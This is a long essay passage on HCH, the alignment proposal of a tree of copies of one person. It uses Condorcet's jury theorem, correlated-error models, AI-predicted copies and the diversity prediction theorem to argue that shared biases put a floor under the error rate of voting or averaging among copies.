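# Correlated errors when every deliberator is a copy of one person

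## A deliberating tree made of copies of one person

HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", is an idealized procedure for answering questions that, like its name, contains itself. One person answers a question with the help of copies of that person, who can ask further copies for help. In AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people want, HCH serves as a model of what someone would conclude after far more thought than anyone has time for. Paul Christiano defined it in *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018), a short essay he first published in January 2016.

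Committees and juries work partly because their members make different mistakes. In HCH, every member is a copy of the same person. This may be a serious defect or matter less than it seems, depending on what kinds of mistakes the person makes and how the copies divide the work.

In Christiano's definition, a man named Hugh has a question-answering machine. For any question, the machine returns exactly the answer Hugh would give if he had the machine. When Hugh consults it, he is in effect consulting a copy of himself who also has the machine, so the consultations form a tree. Hugh is the template, the person everyone in the tree is a copy of. Each copy working on one question is a node. The definition doesn't specify who the template is or how long each node gets to think, so HCH is a family of schemes, as Rafael Harth pointed out in a comment on Christiano's essay.

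Nothing in the definition stops the tree from growing downward forever. If Hugh passes on every question unchanged, he gets an infinite tree of Hughs, none of whom does any work. Another commenter, Vaniver, described a habit that does work, in which Hugh answers whatever he can and splits whatever is too complicated into smaller questions. Circular questions are a worse problem. If question A leads to B and B leads back to A, several sets of answers can fit the definition, and Christiano agreed that HCH then has no unique value.

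### A small tree

Suppose Hugh wants to know whether to have laser eye surgery or keep his glasses. Andreas Stuhlmüller, founder of the research organization Ought, used this question in a talk on how a layperson could judge experts' answers by breaking a big question into checkable ones. The same kind of breakdown makes a small HCH tree, here with invented answers:

| Node | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
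| Top | Should I have laser eye surgery or keep my glasses? | Keep the glasses. |
| A | Which is cheaper over ten years? | Glasses, by about $2,000. |
| B | How serious are the risks of surgery? | Small, but lasting trouble does happen. |
| B1 | Which complications does the latest clinical trial list? | Dry eyes and glare at night, both usually temporary. |
| B2 | Which complications come up in the ten most relevant Reddit posts? | Dry eyes, in two cases for years. |
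| C | How much do my glasses bother me? | A little, in the rain and at the gym. |

The top node asks A, B and C. Node B can't answer from memory, so it asks B1 and B2, who each read something and report back. B combines their reports into one sentence and sends it up. The top node now has three short answers: surgery costs more, it carries a small risk of lasting trouble, and the glasses are only a minor nuisance. The top node decides against surgery.

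The top node never saw the clinical trial, and B1 may not know why it was asked. Messages only travel down when a node asks and up when it answers. This can be wasteful. Vaniver noted that in a tree trying to prove a theorem, thousands of nodes might prove the same lemma without knowing of one another.

### Why anyone would model good judgment this way

Christiano described the idea behind HCH before it had that name, in the essay *implementing our considered judgment*. In the essay, a person has a few days to work on a question and can consult an oracle that instantly returns their own considered judgment on any other question, meaning whatever they would have concluded by the same process. The oracle is useful because most questions depend on other questions, and it helps to have good answers to those first. For example, how long a flight takes depends on the weather, the congestion at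 the destination and the competence of the crew, which in turn depends on each crew member.

In chess, the clearest case, Hugh finds out whether white can force a win by asking copies of himself the same question about every position white's next move could produce. Those copies do the same for black's moves. Copies who get a checkmate just look at the board. If every copy applies the rules correctly, the answer at the top of the tree is correct, even if no copy is good at chess.

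The general hope is that a huge team of copies who are not experts might together match an expert. The copies judge by Hugh's own standards throughout, which is why Christiano offered HCH as a specification of "a human's enlightened judgment". He called it the best precise specification he had, but also said it had plenty of problems. HCH is related to, but more concrete than, coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal to act on what humanity would want if it knew more, thought faster and were more as it wished to be.

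Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed a version that people can try to build by training an AI model. A person splits a question, several copies of the model answer the parts, and the person combines the answers. The model then learns to produce the combined answer on its own, and the next round starts with the improved model. If all goes well, the final model approximates "an exponentially large team of copies" of the person. The method worked on five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network. But Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that these experiments are no evidence that people can split up messy real questions, because a hand-written program did the splitting.

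A commenter named cousin_it asked Christiano to imagine a tree with ten levels, where each node gets one day of thought and ten queries. Christiano guessed that it could do roughly the equivalent of going from no calculus to general relativity, and added that most people were less optimistic. Ten full levels come to about 1.1 billion nodes, or three million years of work. Even so, cousin_it was doubtful, because one day isn't enough for anyone to get fluent in calculus. The objection is a good one. Each node gets only what other nodes wrote down, not their skill, so three million years of work in one-day pieces differs from one long life of study.

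Christiano raised and answered a further objection in *implementing our considered judgment*. If the copies were of a four-year-old and the question were about political economy, the result would probably be no better than the child's first reaction, however many copies took part. He replied that an adult knows to ask things like "How should I approach this question?" and has the time and intelligence to use the answer. Unlike a child, a sufficiently capable template can search for better methods and for its own mistakes. That seems plausible for mistakes the template can recognize, but it is much less clear for others.

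### Noise, personal bias and common bias

Take a plain task: Hugh estimates how long it will take him to get to the airport.

On Monday, Hugh says a trip takes 40 minutes. On Thursday, he says the same trip at the same hour takes 50, though nothing else has changed. This is noise, error that varies from one answer to the next when the same person gets the same question again.

Hugh also hates being late, so he pads every estimate by a quarter of an hour, which his sister doesn't do. The padding is a personal bias, an error that one person makes every time but other people might not make.

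Nearly everybody who makes this estimate, including Hugh, his sister and the neighbors, forgets the walk from the parking lot to the terminal, so their estimates are all too low by the length of the walk. This is a common bias, an error that the people available for the tree all tend to make in the same direction.

A single answer doesn't reveal which kind of error it contains. Someone has to ask Hugh again to find the noise, and compare his answers with other people's to find his personal bias. Neither check detects common bias, so someone also has to time the drive to the airport.

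All three kinds can occur in the eye-surgery tree. Node A might mistype a price, which is noise. If Hugh is unusually squeamish about eyes, so are B, B2 and the top node, and the risk may seem larger to each of them. If people in general give more weight to a vivid story about two unlucky patients than to a table of percentages, the copies of Hugh will too, and so would anyone he might have hired instead. A shared error is one that several nodes make because of the same cause, such as Hugh's squeamishness.

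### How two copies can differ

If all the nodes are Hugh, it may seem odd that they could ever disagree. They can, for four quite different reasons.

Chance is one source of difference between copies. A person's answer may depend on small accidents, such as which word they notice first or which memory comes to mind. If each run of a copy has its own accidents, the same question can get different answers, much as Hugh's airport estimate changes between Monday and Thursday.

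Most nodes in a real tree differ simply because they have different questions. B1 reads a clinical trial while C thinks about going to the gym in glasses. Even two wordings of one question ("Is the surgery safe?" and "How often does the surgery go wrong?") may lead Hugh to think about different things.

Whoever sets up the tree can also start the copies in different states or give them different notes. One copy might be Hugh after a good night's sleep and another Hugh at the end of a long day. One might have a page of instructions on how to check medical claims. In Christiano's early essay, every consultation is "the same two days unfolding over and over again", with the person and the surroundings held fixed and only the question and the oracle's replies changed.

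Without any of these differences, the copies are useless as a check on one another. Deterministic copies that get the same question in the same state all give the same answer, so a unanimous vote of ten thousand copies provides exactly as much information as asking Hugh once.

The remaining source of difference lies outside Hugh altogether. It appears when the copies are predictions.

### Copies that an AI predicts

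Nobody has a perfect copy of a person, so a buildable HCH would have to use an AI's predictions of what the person would say. Christiano distinguished two ways to do this. The AI could try to predict the output of the whole ideal tree, or each node could be a separate prediction of what the person would say after consulting other such predictions. Christiano expected the tree of predictions to be less accurate but easier to build.

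Jessica Taylor, a former research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, analyzed such a tree in *Predicting HCH using expert advice* (2016). Taylor treated the real person as a function H that turns a question into a probability distribution over answers, and wrote Ĥ for the AI's best prediction of H. Even if Ĥ is about as good on any single question as the available evidence allows, the result of combining many predictions can still be badly wrong.

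Suppose an AI can determine that a person will answer 0 to one of two questions and 1 to the other, but not which answer goes with which question. The best prediction for each question alone is a coin flip. The person's real answers always add up to 1, but two separate coin flips add up to 0 a quarter of the time and to 2 another quarter. The total is therefore wrong half the time, even though each prediction is as good as it could be.

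In Taylor's other, simpler example, an AI doesn't know Bob's favorite color and makes two separate predictions of what he would say it is. The real Bob has one favorite color and gives it both times, but the predicted Bob may say blue and then green. If the AI gives each color *c* the probability *p<sub>c</sub>*, the two answers match with probability Σ *p<sub>c</sub>*². With 50 percent on blue, 30 on green and 20 on red, that is 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38, so the predicted answers differ 62 percent of the time.

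In principle, the AI could keep track of which answers belong together. But a predictor that treats Bob's answers as unrelated looks perfectly good on any one question, so single-question tests can't catch the mistake. Tests with many questions at once take more resources and still cover only a tiny part of a large tree. Taylor more or less gave up on predicting large trees with the connections between answers intact, but thought the tree of separate guesses would still be useful as a collaboration among clones with slightly different personalities. Taylor reported that Christiano was optimistic about it too.

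The predicted Hughs differ because the AI is uncertain about Hugh, so their differences don't answer the complaint that HCH's members are all alike. Suppose the real Hugh would always put the risk of lasting eye trouble at 6 percent. The AI can't tell whether he is a cautious man, who would say 6, or a relaxed one, who would say 2, and it thinks both equally likely. Half of a thousand predicted Hughs say 6, half say 2, and the average is about 4. No node has read a trial that the others missed. The 4 is the AI's average guess about what Hugh would say, and adding nodes only makes the estimate of that average more precise.

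Suppose the AI now reads Hugh's diary and learns that he is cautious. All thousand nodes then answer 6, and the disagreement disappears even though nobody has learned anything about eye surgery. A second opinion from another doctor would still stand after someone read the diary. The spread in the nodes' earlier answers measured the AI's uncertainty about Hugh and did not reflect a second point of view on the question.

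An AI that knows very little about Hugh, however, has to fill the gaps with what it knows about people in general, so its predicted Hughs may resemble a crowd of different people. If Hugh is an odd case, their average could even be closer to the truth than his own answer. But any insight in that average comes from other people, through the AI's training data, so the result is no longer Hugh's judgment.

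Studies of "digital twins", AI models that answer as one particular person, give a rough idea of how large these errors are. The public Twin-2K-500 dataset covers 2,058 Americans who answered four rounds of questions. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) describes how the last round repeated 17 tasks from the earlier ones, which lets researchers compare people's answers with their own earlier answers. According to *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026), the dataset's basic twins reached 71.7 percent accuracy, about 87.7 percent of the human benchmark. This implies that people matched their own earlier answers roughly 82 percent of the time. The remaining 18 points are noise, plus any real changes of mind between rounds. The twins scored about ten points lower than the people did, and that difference is the predictor's error.

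Copies can also agree when the predictor knows little about the person. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) gave four models people's Facebook posts and had them fill in a 60-item personality questionnaire as those people. The posts did not reliably help. For people with very high or very low scores, the models often stayed close to the middle of the scale. GPT-4 and the other models tested are old, and Facebook posts are limited evidence, so a current model with long interviews may well do better. But this kind of failure is a problem for HCH. An AI that falls back on the typical answer will have every predicted Bob say his favorite color is blue. If it is actually green, all the copies share an error that Bob himself would never make.

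Adding copies can mean redundancy, where several nodes answer the same question and their answers are combined, or decomposition, where the question is split into different sub-questions, as in the eye-surgery tree. Either way, a large tree may contain a billion copies of Hugh, each prone to Hugh's errors. Which of those errors does adding copies remove?

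## Majority votes among copies: what the jury theorem allows

The simplest way to use redundancy is to take a vote. Suppose Hugh puts a yes-or-no question to 101 copies of himself and goes with the majority. According to the jury theorem, the majority should be right much more often than Hugh alone, even if he is only slightly better than a coin toss.

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published the result in 1785, and it now goes by the name of Condorcet's jury theorem. It concerns a group that decides by majority between two answers, exactly one of which is correct. (Whether moral questions have correct answers is a separate problem.) The theorem has two premises:

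- Competence: every voter has the same probability *p* of being right, and *p* is greater than 1/2.
- Independence: whether one voter is right has no bearing on how likely any other voter is to be right.

If both hold, the majority of an odd-numbered group becomes more likely to be right as the group grows, and the probability approaches 1.

If three voters are each independently right 60 percent of the time, all three are right with probability 0.216 and exactly two with probability 0.432, so the majority is right with probability 0.648. That probability rises to about 0.85 with 25 voters and about 0.98 with 101. In a very large group, each voter need be only slightly better than chance. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012), in *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*, calculated that the majority of 100,000 voters, each right 51 percent of the time, would be right with probability 0.99999999987.

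The proof of the limit is short. Independent voters with the same competence are like repeated tosses of a coin that lands on the right answer with probability *p*. By the law of large numbers, the share of right votes approaches *p* as the number of voters *n* grows. Its typical distance from *p* is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). When *p* is 0.6, that distance is about 0.10 for 25 voters, so the share fairly often falls below one half. For 10,000 voters it is about 0.005, and the share would have to miss *p* by twenty times that to fall below one half, which practically never happens. With enough voters, the same holds for any *p* above one half.

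Showing that every enlargement helps requires a different argument. Two people added to an odd-numbered group can change the verdict only if the majority led by one vote and both newcomers vote against it. They are *p*/(1 − *p*) times as likely to correct a wrong verdict as to overturn a right one, or 1.5 times as likely at a competence of 0.6.

If the theorem applied to copies, a majority vote among enough copies of anyone who beats a coin toss would be almost infallible on yes-or-no questions. Copies even satisfy one part of the competence premise better than real jurors do, because they all have the same ability. But the same reasoning would make every large democracy almost infallible, which isn't believable. Dietrich and Spiekermann blame the independence premise for this conclusion.

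### How isolated voters err together

Voters can fail to be independent even if they don't talk to each other. Dietrich and Spiekermann used the example of a panel of economists to show why. Late in 2007, as American house prices start to fall, a government wants to know whether a recession is coming. It asks many economists, keeps them strictly apart and adopts the majority view.

The economists have all read the same statistics. If banks' balance sheets look much healthier than they are, most reasonable economists will wrongly predict growth. They also learned much the same theories, so a bad assumption about credit markets affects all of them. Even the weather could matter if it gives everybody a headache on the day of the vote. The economists' errors are correlated because they have common causes, even though none of the economists influenced another.

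Dietrich (2008), in *The Premises of Condorcet’s Jury Theorem Are Not Simultaneously Justified*, gave a more drastic example. Suppose an observer knows the right answer and learns that 99 of the first 100 voters got it wrong, but hasn't seen the remaining vote. The observer should expect that voter to be wrong too, since something about the case is evidently misleading people. If the votes were independent, the observer could learn nothing about the last one from the other 99.

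A standard way to restore independence goes back to the philosopher Hans Reichenbach. If two things don't affect each other, any correlation between them comes from common causes and disappears once those causes are held fixed. The economists' votes are then conditionally independent, meaning that someone who already knows exactly what data, theories and weather the economists had in common learns nothing more about the second economist's vote from the first one's.

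This repair undermines the other premise, that each voter is more likely to be right than wrong. Economists may well be right about most yes-or-no questions in economics. But holding the common causes fixed means considering one particular question, along with its evidence and every other circumstance that affects more than one voter. On that question, their probability of being right may be far below one half. A yes-or-no question is misleading for a person who is more likely to get it wrong than right. In a criminal trial, for example, if an innocent defendant falsely confesses to protect the real murderer, the question of guilt is misleading for nearly any juror.

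Dietrich concluded that no single way of assigning the probabilities justifies both the competence premise and the independence premise. Averaged over all the cases that might come before a court, judges are plausibly competent but their errors are correlated, while on one fixed case their errors are independent but nobody can tell whether they are competent. For example, if all the evidence points to guilt, an observer may predict that almost every judge will vote to convict. The judges' competence on that case is then close to 1 if the defendant is guilty and close to 0 if not. The observer can't tell which without already knowing whether the defendant is guilty, and that knowledge would make the vote unnecessary.

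### The best a very large group can do

Dietrich and Spiekermann proposed a jury theorem that avoids this conflict. It still assumes that votes are independent conditional on the question, including all common causes, but it no longer requires competence above one half on every question. Competence only has to exceed one half by any given amount at least as often as it falls short by that amount. For example, a competence of 0.7 must be at least as common as one of 0.3. All voters must still have the same competence on any one question.

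Under these premises, larger groups still do at least as well as smaller ones, but they are no longer infallible in the limit. The probability of a right majority approaches

P(competence on the question > 1/2) + ½ · P(competence on the question = 1/2).

The law of large numbers again explains this, applied to each question separately. If every voter has a 0.6 probability of being right on a question, the share of right votes settles at 0.6 as the group grows, and the majority is right. On a misleading question, where that probability is 0.4, the share settles at 0.4 and the majority is wrong. On a neutral question, where it is exactly 0.5, the vote remains a coin toss however many people take part. A very large group that faces 70 percent easy questions, 20 percent misleading ones and 10 percent neutral ones will therefore be right 75 percent of the time.

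How far the voters' accuracy is above or below one half affects only how many voters it takes to get close to this limit.

Without the theorem's condition that competence be more often high than low, adding experts can make a group less accurate. Dietrich and Spiekermann imagined experts who are right with probability 0.99 on half of all questions and 0.49 on the other half. This violates the condition, because competence of 0.49 is common and competence of 0.51 never occurs. A single expert is right with probability 0.74. Three experts do slightly better, at 0.742, but accuracy then falls to about 0.71 for 101 experts and 0.51 for 10,001, and it approaches 0.50 as the group grows. Extra experts add almost nothing on the easy questions, and on the hard ones they turn each expert's slight tendency to be wrong into a near certainty that the majority is wrong.

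Something similar can happen in animal groups. National Geographic reported on mathematical models by Couzin and Kao in which animals choose between two options, such as two feeding sites, using cues that differ in reliability and in how strongly they are correlated. As expected, groups chose better than individuals. But groups of 5 to 20 also chose better than an infinitely large crowd, which surprised the researchers.

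### When the common cause is a whole mind

The economists have common causes such as public data and textbook theories, but they differ in much else. Dietrich counted a voter's genes and schooling among the private causes of a vote, which affect only that voter. For copies of Hugh, these are common causes too, along with his memories, his prejudices, the books he never read and his mood when he was copied. If an AI predicts the copies, its picture of Hugh is another common cause.

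The private causes that remain are the accidents of each run and any evidence that only one copy gets. *Jury Theorems* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2021) gives the example of doctors who each run an independent test for a virus on the same patient. It suggests that a large group could be infallible perhaps only in a setup like this, with an unlimited supply of fresh and independent evidence. A hundred copies of Hugh who each run a separate test would have more evidence than a hundred copies reading the same result. But if Hugh misunderstands how to read the test, every copy misreads its own result.

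Now suppose that the copies all have the same evidence and the only private causes are accidents. Say that Hugh is right with probability 0.8 on 70 percent of the questions he faces and with probability 0.2 on the other 30 percent. One copy is then right with probability

0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62.

A majority of three copies answers an easy question correctly with probability 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896. For a misleading question, swapping 0.8 and 0.2 in the formula gives 0.104. Weighting these results by the share of each question type gives 0.7 × 0.896 + 0.3 × 0.104, or about 0.66. The last column shows how voters with the same average competence, 0.62, would do if they were independent, as Condorcet's theorem requires.

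| Voters | Copies, easy questions | Copies, misleading questions | Copies, all questions | Independent voters, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| 5 | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| 11 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| 101 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.70 | 0.99 |

A majority vote among eleven copies is already about as accurate as a vote among copies can be, and a billion copies would still be right 70 percent of the time. The majority of 101 independent voters is wrong less than 1 percent of the time, while the majority of 101 copies is wrong 30 percent of the time, even though one member of each group would do equally well on a long mixed test.

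On the misleading questions, voting makes Hugh less accurate. Suppose his drive to the airport takes 40 minutes and the question is whether it will take more than 45. His raw guesses scatter around 40, but his padding brings his estimate to about 55, so he usually answers yes. Occasionally his raw guess is so low that he answers no and is right by luck. In a vote among many copies, these lucky answers are outvoted, so the majority gives his usual wrong answer.

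A majority vote removes noise, which helps on easy questions but hurts on misleading ones. In the example, a vote among an unlimited number of copies gains 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 on easy questions, because noise no longer causes wrong answers. It loses 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 on misleading questions, where a single copy was sometimes right only because of noise. Overall, accuracy rises by 0.08, from 0.62 to 0.70.

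Most of this gain would vanish if Hugh were more consistent. Dietrich noted that fixing all the common causes may leave very little randomness in how people vote. An ideally rational person whose evidence is all shared would always vote the same way, since a bad night's sleep wouldn't affect their beliefs. Copies have many more common causes than ordinary voters, so they should come closer to always voting the same way. If Hugh were right with probability 0.98 on the 70 percent and 0.02 on the rest, one copy would score 0.692. Unlimited copies would still score 0.70, so a huge tree would add less than one percentage point.

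These numbers are invented. The result depends entirely on what share of hard questions are misleading for a particular careful thinker, and nobody has measured that share for anyone. Somebody who thinks Hugh is rarely misled will find a vote among his copies satisfactory, but it's hard to see how the number of copies could support that view.

### A floor under the error rate

The example's 30 percent is a case of a general rule, which Aksu (2026), in *Odds Law*, derived for any group of problem-solvers with shared causes of error. Let *S* stand for everything that the voters have in common on an occasion, including the question. Once *S* is fixed, each voter is right with probability *p*(*S*), independently of the others. The derivation then goes as follows:

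1. For any fixed *S*, the share of right votes approaches *p*(*S*) as the number of voters grows, by the law of large numbers.
2. The majority therefore ends up right if *p*(*S*) is above 1/2 and wrong if it is below.
3. Averaged over all the occasions that may arise, the probability of a wrong majority approaches P(*p*(*S*) < 1/2), provided that *p*(*S*) is never exactly 1/2.

The vote's error rate cannot fall below that probability, however many copies vote. This is the same limit that Dietrich and Spiekermann found, stated in terms of errors. Aksu concluded that organizations which clone one fallible problem-solver "inherit its blind spots no matter how large they grow".

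The vote approaches the floor quickly when competence is well away from one half. By a standard bound that Aksu used, a majority of *n* voters is right on a misleading question with probability at most exp(−2*n*(1/2 − *p*)²). For Hugh's misleading questions, where *p* is 0.2, a majority of 25 copies is right at most about 1 time in 90.

For copies, the assumption that voters are all alike once *S* is fixed follows from their being interchangeable. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that any endless supply of voters has this structure if swapping voters doesn't change the probabilities. The economist Krishna Ladha built a jury theorem on that condition in 1993. Copies of one person who start in the same state with the same question really are interchangeable, whereas treating real voters as interchangeable mostly reflects an observer's ignorance about who is better.

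Shared causes don't always produce a floor on the error rate, though. Another template, Ruth, might always be right on half of all questions and right with probability 0.51 on the rest. Her copies would still tend to be right or wrong together, because some questions are much easier for her than others. But she is more likely to be right than wrong on every question, so the correlation slows the vote's improvement without stopping its accuracy from approaching 1 as copies are added. A majority vote among 101 copies would be right with probability about 0.79, and one among 10,001 about 0.99.

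Hugh and Ruth make a useful pair, because their copies' errors are almost equally correlated. In Aksu's model, the error correlation between two voters is the variance of *p*(*S*) divided by *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the average competence. For Hugh, this is

(0.7 × 0.18² + 0.3 × 0.42²) / (0.62 × 0.38) ≈ 0.32,

since his competence lies 0.18 above his average on the easy questions and 0.42 below it on the misleading ones. The same calculation for Ruth also gives 0.32. One of them has a permanent error rate of 30 percent and the other has none. An error correlation by itself therefore can't show how well a large vote will do. What counts is how often competence falls below one half.

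The choice of distribution obscures this in some models. In the model for Aksu's simulations, each voter's result depends on a shared and a private score, both drawn from a bell curve. Because a bell curve has no end, there is always some chance of a shared score bad enough to push everyone below one half, so any positive correlation produces a floor on the majority's error rate. For voters with an average competence of 0.62, the floor is about 17 percent if the shared score accounts for a tenth of the variance, but only about 0.1 percent if it accounts for a hundredth. Only evidence about people can show whether real shared errors behave like this.

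### Following a leader

An older model of dependence gives the voters an opinion leader. Each voter follows the leader's judgment with probability π and otherwise relies on their own. Boland, Proschan and Tong introduced the model in 1989, with a leader as competent as the voters.

If the leader is wrong, each voter is right with probability *p*(1 − π), because they have to ignore the leader and then get it right themselves. The majority can correct the leader only if this probability is above one half. For voters with a competence of 0.62, that requires π to be below about 0.19. Above that, a very large crowd is right exactly when the leader is, so it is right with probability 0.62, the same as a single voter. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013) make this point in *Independent Opinions?* about a majority that blindly follows one leader.

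Karge (2026), in *Bridging Dependence*, shows that if leader and voters are equally competent, the correlation between two votes is π². The threshold of 0.19 therefore corresponds to a correlation of less than 0.04, far below Ruth's harmless 0.32. Above that threshold, the majority can't become reliable however many people vote, because a mistaken leader makes each voter more likely to be wrong than right.

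The nodes of an HCH tree don't see how their siblings vote, so no copy can lead the others, but a shared document can. Suppose whoever sets up the tree gives every copy the same page of notes on eye surgery, and a copy who is tired or unsure adopts the verdict on the page. If that happens more than about one time in five, the majority vote of a thousand copies will simply match the notes' verdict.

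### Making fewer questions misleading

Adding copies can't lower the floor on the error rate, so the only way to lower it is to improve the template's competence. Dietrich and Spiekermann made the same point about democracies. In Condorcet's version of the theorem, educating voters is almost a waste of effort, because a large enough crowd is almost certain to be right anyway. Letting voters discuss the question beforehand puts their independence at risk. In the newer version, education and discussion can both raise the limit on the group's accuracy by turning some misleading questions into easy ones. Discussion no longer threatens independence, because it counts as one of the common causes that the theorem holds fixed. It can still lower competence if the most persuasive person is wrong.

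For Hugh, the equivalent might be a week to think instead of an hour, or a course in statistics before anyone copies him. Even a small improvement on a question can correct a large vote if it raises his competence above one half. If his competence on a third of the misleading questions rose from 0.2 to 0.55, a single copy's overall score would rise by only 3.5 points, to 0.655, but a large vote's score would rise from 0.70 to 0.80.

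Dietrich remarked that people who notice they are wrong more often than right can reverse their answers. If all of Hugh's misleading questions were about travel times, and he knew it, he could flip his answers to questions about travel times. He would then be right with probability 0.8 on everything, and a vote among his copies would approach certainty. But to know which answers to flip, he needs a record of how long his trips actually took. Asking more copies won't give him one, because about four fifths of them agree whether a question is easy or misleading.

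## Averages among copies: noise, shared bias and spread

Many questions in an HCH tree have numerical answers. Node A in the eye-surgery tree has to estimate what glasses cost over ten years, and the answer to Hugh's airport question is a number of minutes. If several copies answer such a question, the node above them can average their estimates instead of counting votes. In the average, an estimate that is too high can cancel one that is too low.

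### The diversity prediction theorem

Suppose two copies of Hugh estimate the drive to the airport, which really takes 40 minutes. One says 50 and the other says 60. Their squared errors are 100 and 400, which average 250. The mean of the two estimates is 55, and its squared error is 15², or 225. The difference between 250 and 225 is 25, which is exactly the spread, the average squared distance of the estimates from their own mean. (Each is 5 minutes away from 55.)

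The same relation holds for any set of estimates. Scott Page, in the slides *Leveraging Diversity*, calls it the diversity prediction theorem and sums it up as crowd error equals average error minus diversity. For estimates *x<sub>i</sub>* from *n* people, with mean *c* and true value θ,

(*c* − θ)² = (1/*n*) Σ (*x<sub>i</sub>* − θ)² − (1/*n*) Σ (*x<sub>i</sub>* − *c*)².

The proof has three steps:

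1. Split each person's error into the distance from the mean and the error of the mean: *x<sub>i</sub>* − θ = (*x<sub>i</sub>* − *c*) + (*c* − θ).
2. Square both sides: (*x<sub>i</sub>* − θ)² = (*x<sub>i</sub>* − *c*)² + 2(*x<sub>i</sub>* − *c*)(*c* − θ) + (*c* − θ)².
3. Average over everyone. The distances from the mean add up to zero, so the middle term disappears. Moving the spread to the other side gives the theorem.

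Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal Errors and Misuse of Mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, points out that this is a version of Pythagoras' theorem in which the average individual error is the square on the hypotenuse. In machine learning, Krogh and Vedelsby published the same result in 1994 for groups of predictive models.

Page's favorite illustration is the ox-weighing contest that Francis Galton analyzed in 1907. The average squared error of the individual guesses was 2,956.0, which means that individuals typically missed by more than 50 pounds. The spread was 2,955.4, so the squared error of the mean was 0.6, a miss of less than one pound.

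If a thousand deterministic copies of Hugh all say 55, the spread is zero and the group is exactly as wrong as one member. Copies that vary can gain from averaging, but by the theorem the gain can't exceed the size of their disagreement.

The theorem makes no assumptions about the estimators, who can be incompetent or copy from each other. A LessWrong essay, *Collective Error = Average Individual Error*, observes that it would even hold for the brightness of fireflies, treated as a set of estimates. The guarantee is correspondingly weak. The mean's squared error can't exceed the average squared error of the individual estimates, but a few terrible guesses can make that average very large. Reia and Fontanari (2020), in *Wisdom of crowds*, found an economic forecast in which 85 percent of the 39 forecasters came closer to the true value than the group's mean did, because four others were wildly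 off.

### More spread can mean more error

The formula subtracts the spread from the average individual error, so the group error is large whenever the average individual error is much larger than the spread, even if both are huge. In a lecture that Romaniega quotes, Page said instead that a large group error requires small diversity, and he attributed the madness of crowds to "like-minded individuals who are all incorrect". His claim encouraged people to read the formula as a reason to make the spread as large as possible.

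The spread and the average individual error come from the same estimates, so changing one generally changes the other. In Romaniega's example, two people estimate a quantity whose true value is one half. When their spread rises from 0.04 to 0.14, the squared error of their mean rises more than fortyfold, from about 0.0025 to about 0.1056. Page gave better advice in a later book, *The Diversity Bonus*, warning against simply choosing the people who differ most, because a group with a very high spread must have an even higher average error.

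A group's spread also doesn't show how accurate its mean is. *How the wisdom of crowds, and of the crowd within, are affected by expertise* gives two sets of guesses at a quantity whose true value is 0. One set is 12, −14 and 3, and the other is 0, −2 and 1. The spreads are 116.22 and 1.56, but both means are off by one third.

In *Prediction diversity and selective attention in the wisdom of crowds*, Nobre and Fontanari (2020) found no significant connection between the spread of a group's guesses and the group's error. They asked students in São Paulo to guess how many candies a jar held, how long a strip of paper was and how many pages a book had. The mean guess was 16.5 percent too low for the candies, 1.8 percent too low for the strip and 28.4 percent too low for the book. They then drew thousands of random subgroups from the students' answers and compared each subgroup's spread with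 its error. For the candies, the correlations lay between −0.005 and 0.07.

This evidence is weaker than it looks because the subgroups came from the same pool of students and mostly shared the same bias, so the results reveal little about what a really different group would do. Reia and Fontanari avoided the problem by using separate forecasts of American economic output from 1968 to 2019. In those forecasts, larger spread went with larger group error, with correlations of 0.31 for the current quarter, 0.25 for two quarters ahead and 0.14 for four. But they also simulated forecasters with no bias and still found a positive correlation, of about 0.4. When a quantity is hard to predict, people disagree more and the group misses by more. The data therefore count against reading high spread as a sign of accuracy, but they don't show whether adding a different sort of forecaster to a given panel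 would help.

In the candy experiment, subgroups of five were the most likely to have a mean within 5 percent of the right number, with a 14 percent chance. A single randomly chosen guess was more likely to be that close than the mean of twenty or more. The students' guesses centered on a wrong number, so the means of large groups reliably fell near it, while single students and small groups sometimes got lucky. Similarly, when copies vote on a misleading question, the common wrong answer outvotes the occasional lucky right one. For the paper strip, where the students had almost no common bias, accuracy kept improving with group size.

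### Why the benefit depends on squaring

In the airport example, the two copies missed by 10 and 20 minutes, or 15 on average. The mean of their estimates also missed by 15 minutes, so averaging didn't reduce the error in minutes. It reduced the squared error only because squaring penalizes a 20-minute miss four times as heavily as a 10-minute one.

Averaging reduces the typical error in minutes only if some estimates are too high and others too low. Hugh's padding pushes nearly all his copies' estimates to the same side of the truth. Their mean is more predictable than a single estimate, which may be useful, but on average it is no closer to the truth.

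The LessWrong essay describes a professor who tells students that they all missed the answer to a problem in the same direction, and that each will lose points equal to the square root of their error. The students lose fewer points on average if they keep their own answers than if they all hand in the class average. With errors of 10 and 20, the average penalty is about 3.82, and the penalty for the mean is about 3.87. The essay concludes that talking to one another might well still help the students, but the formula can't be the reason. They would have to exchange arguments and find the mistake.

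The choice of combining rule matters too. Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, note that people often cite the 1994 result to explain why every method of combining models works, although it covers only squared error with a plain mean. They derived similar formulas for several other measures of error, each with its own combining rule. They advise treating disagreement as one side of a trade-off, because increasing it can reduce individual accuracy by more than the added disagreement makes up for.

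### One formula for all three kinds of error

The theorem describes estimates that people have already made. Predicting whether another copy or another person would help more requires a model of where the errors come from.

Suppose *m* different people each answer the same question *k* times. Let the error of any one answer be

*b* + *t* + *e*.

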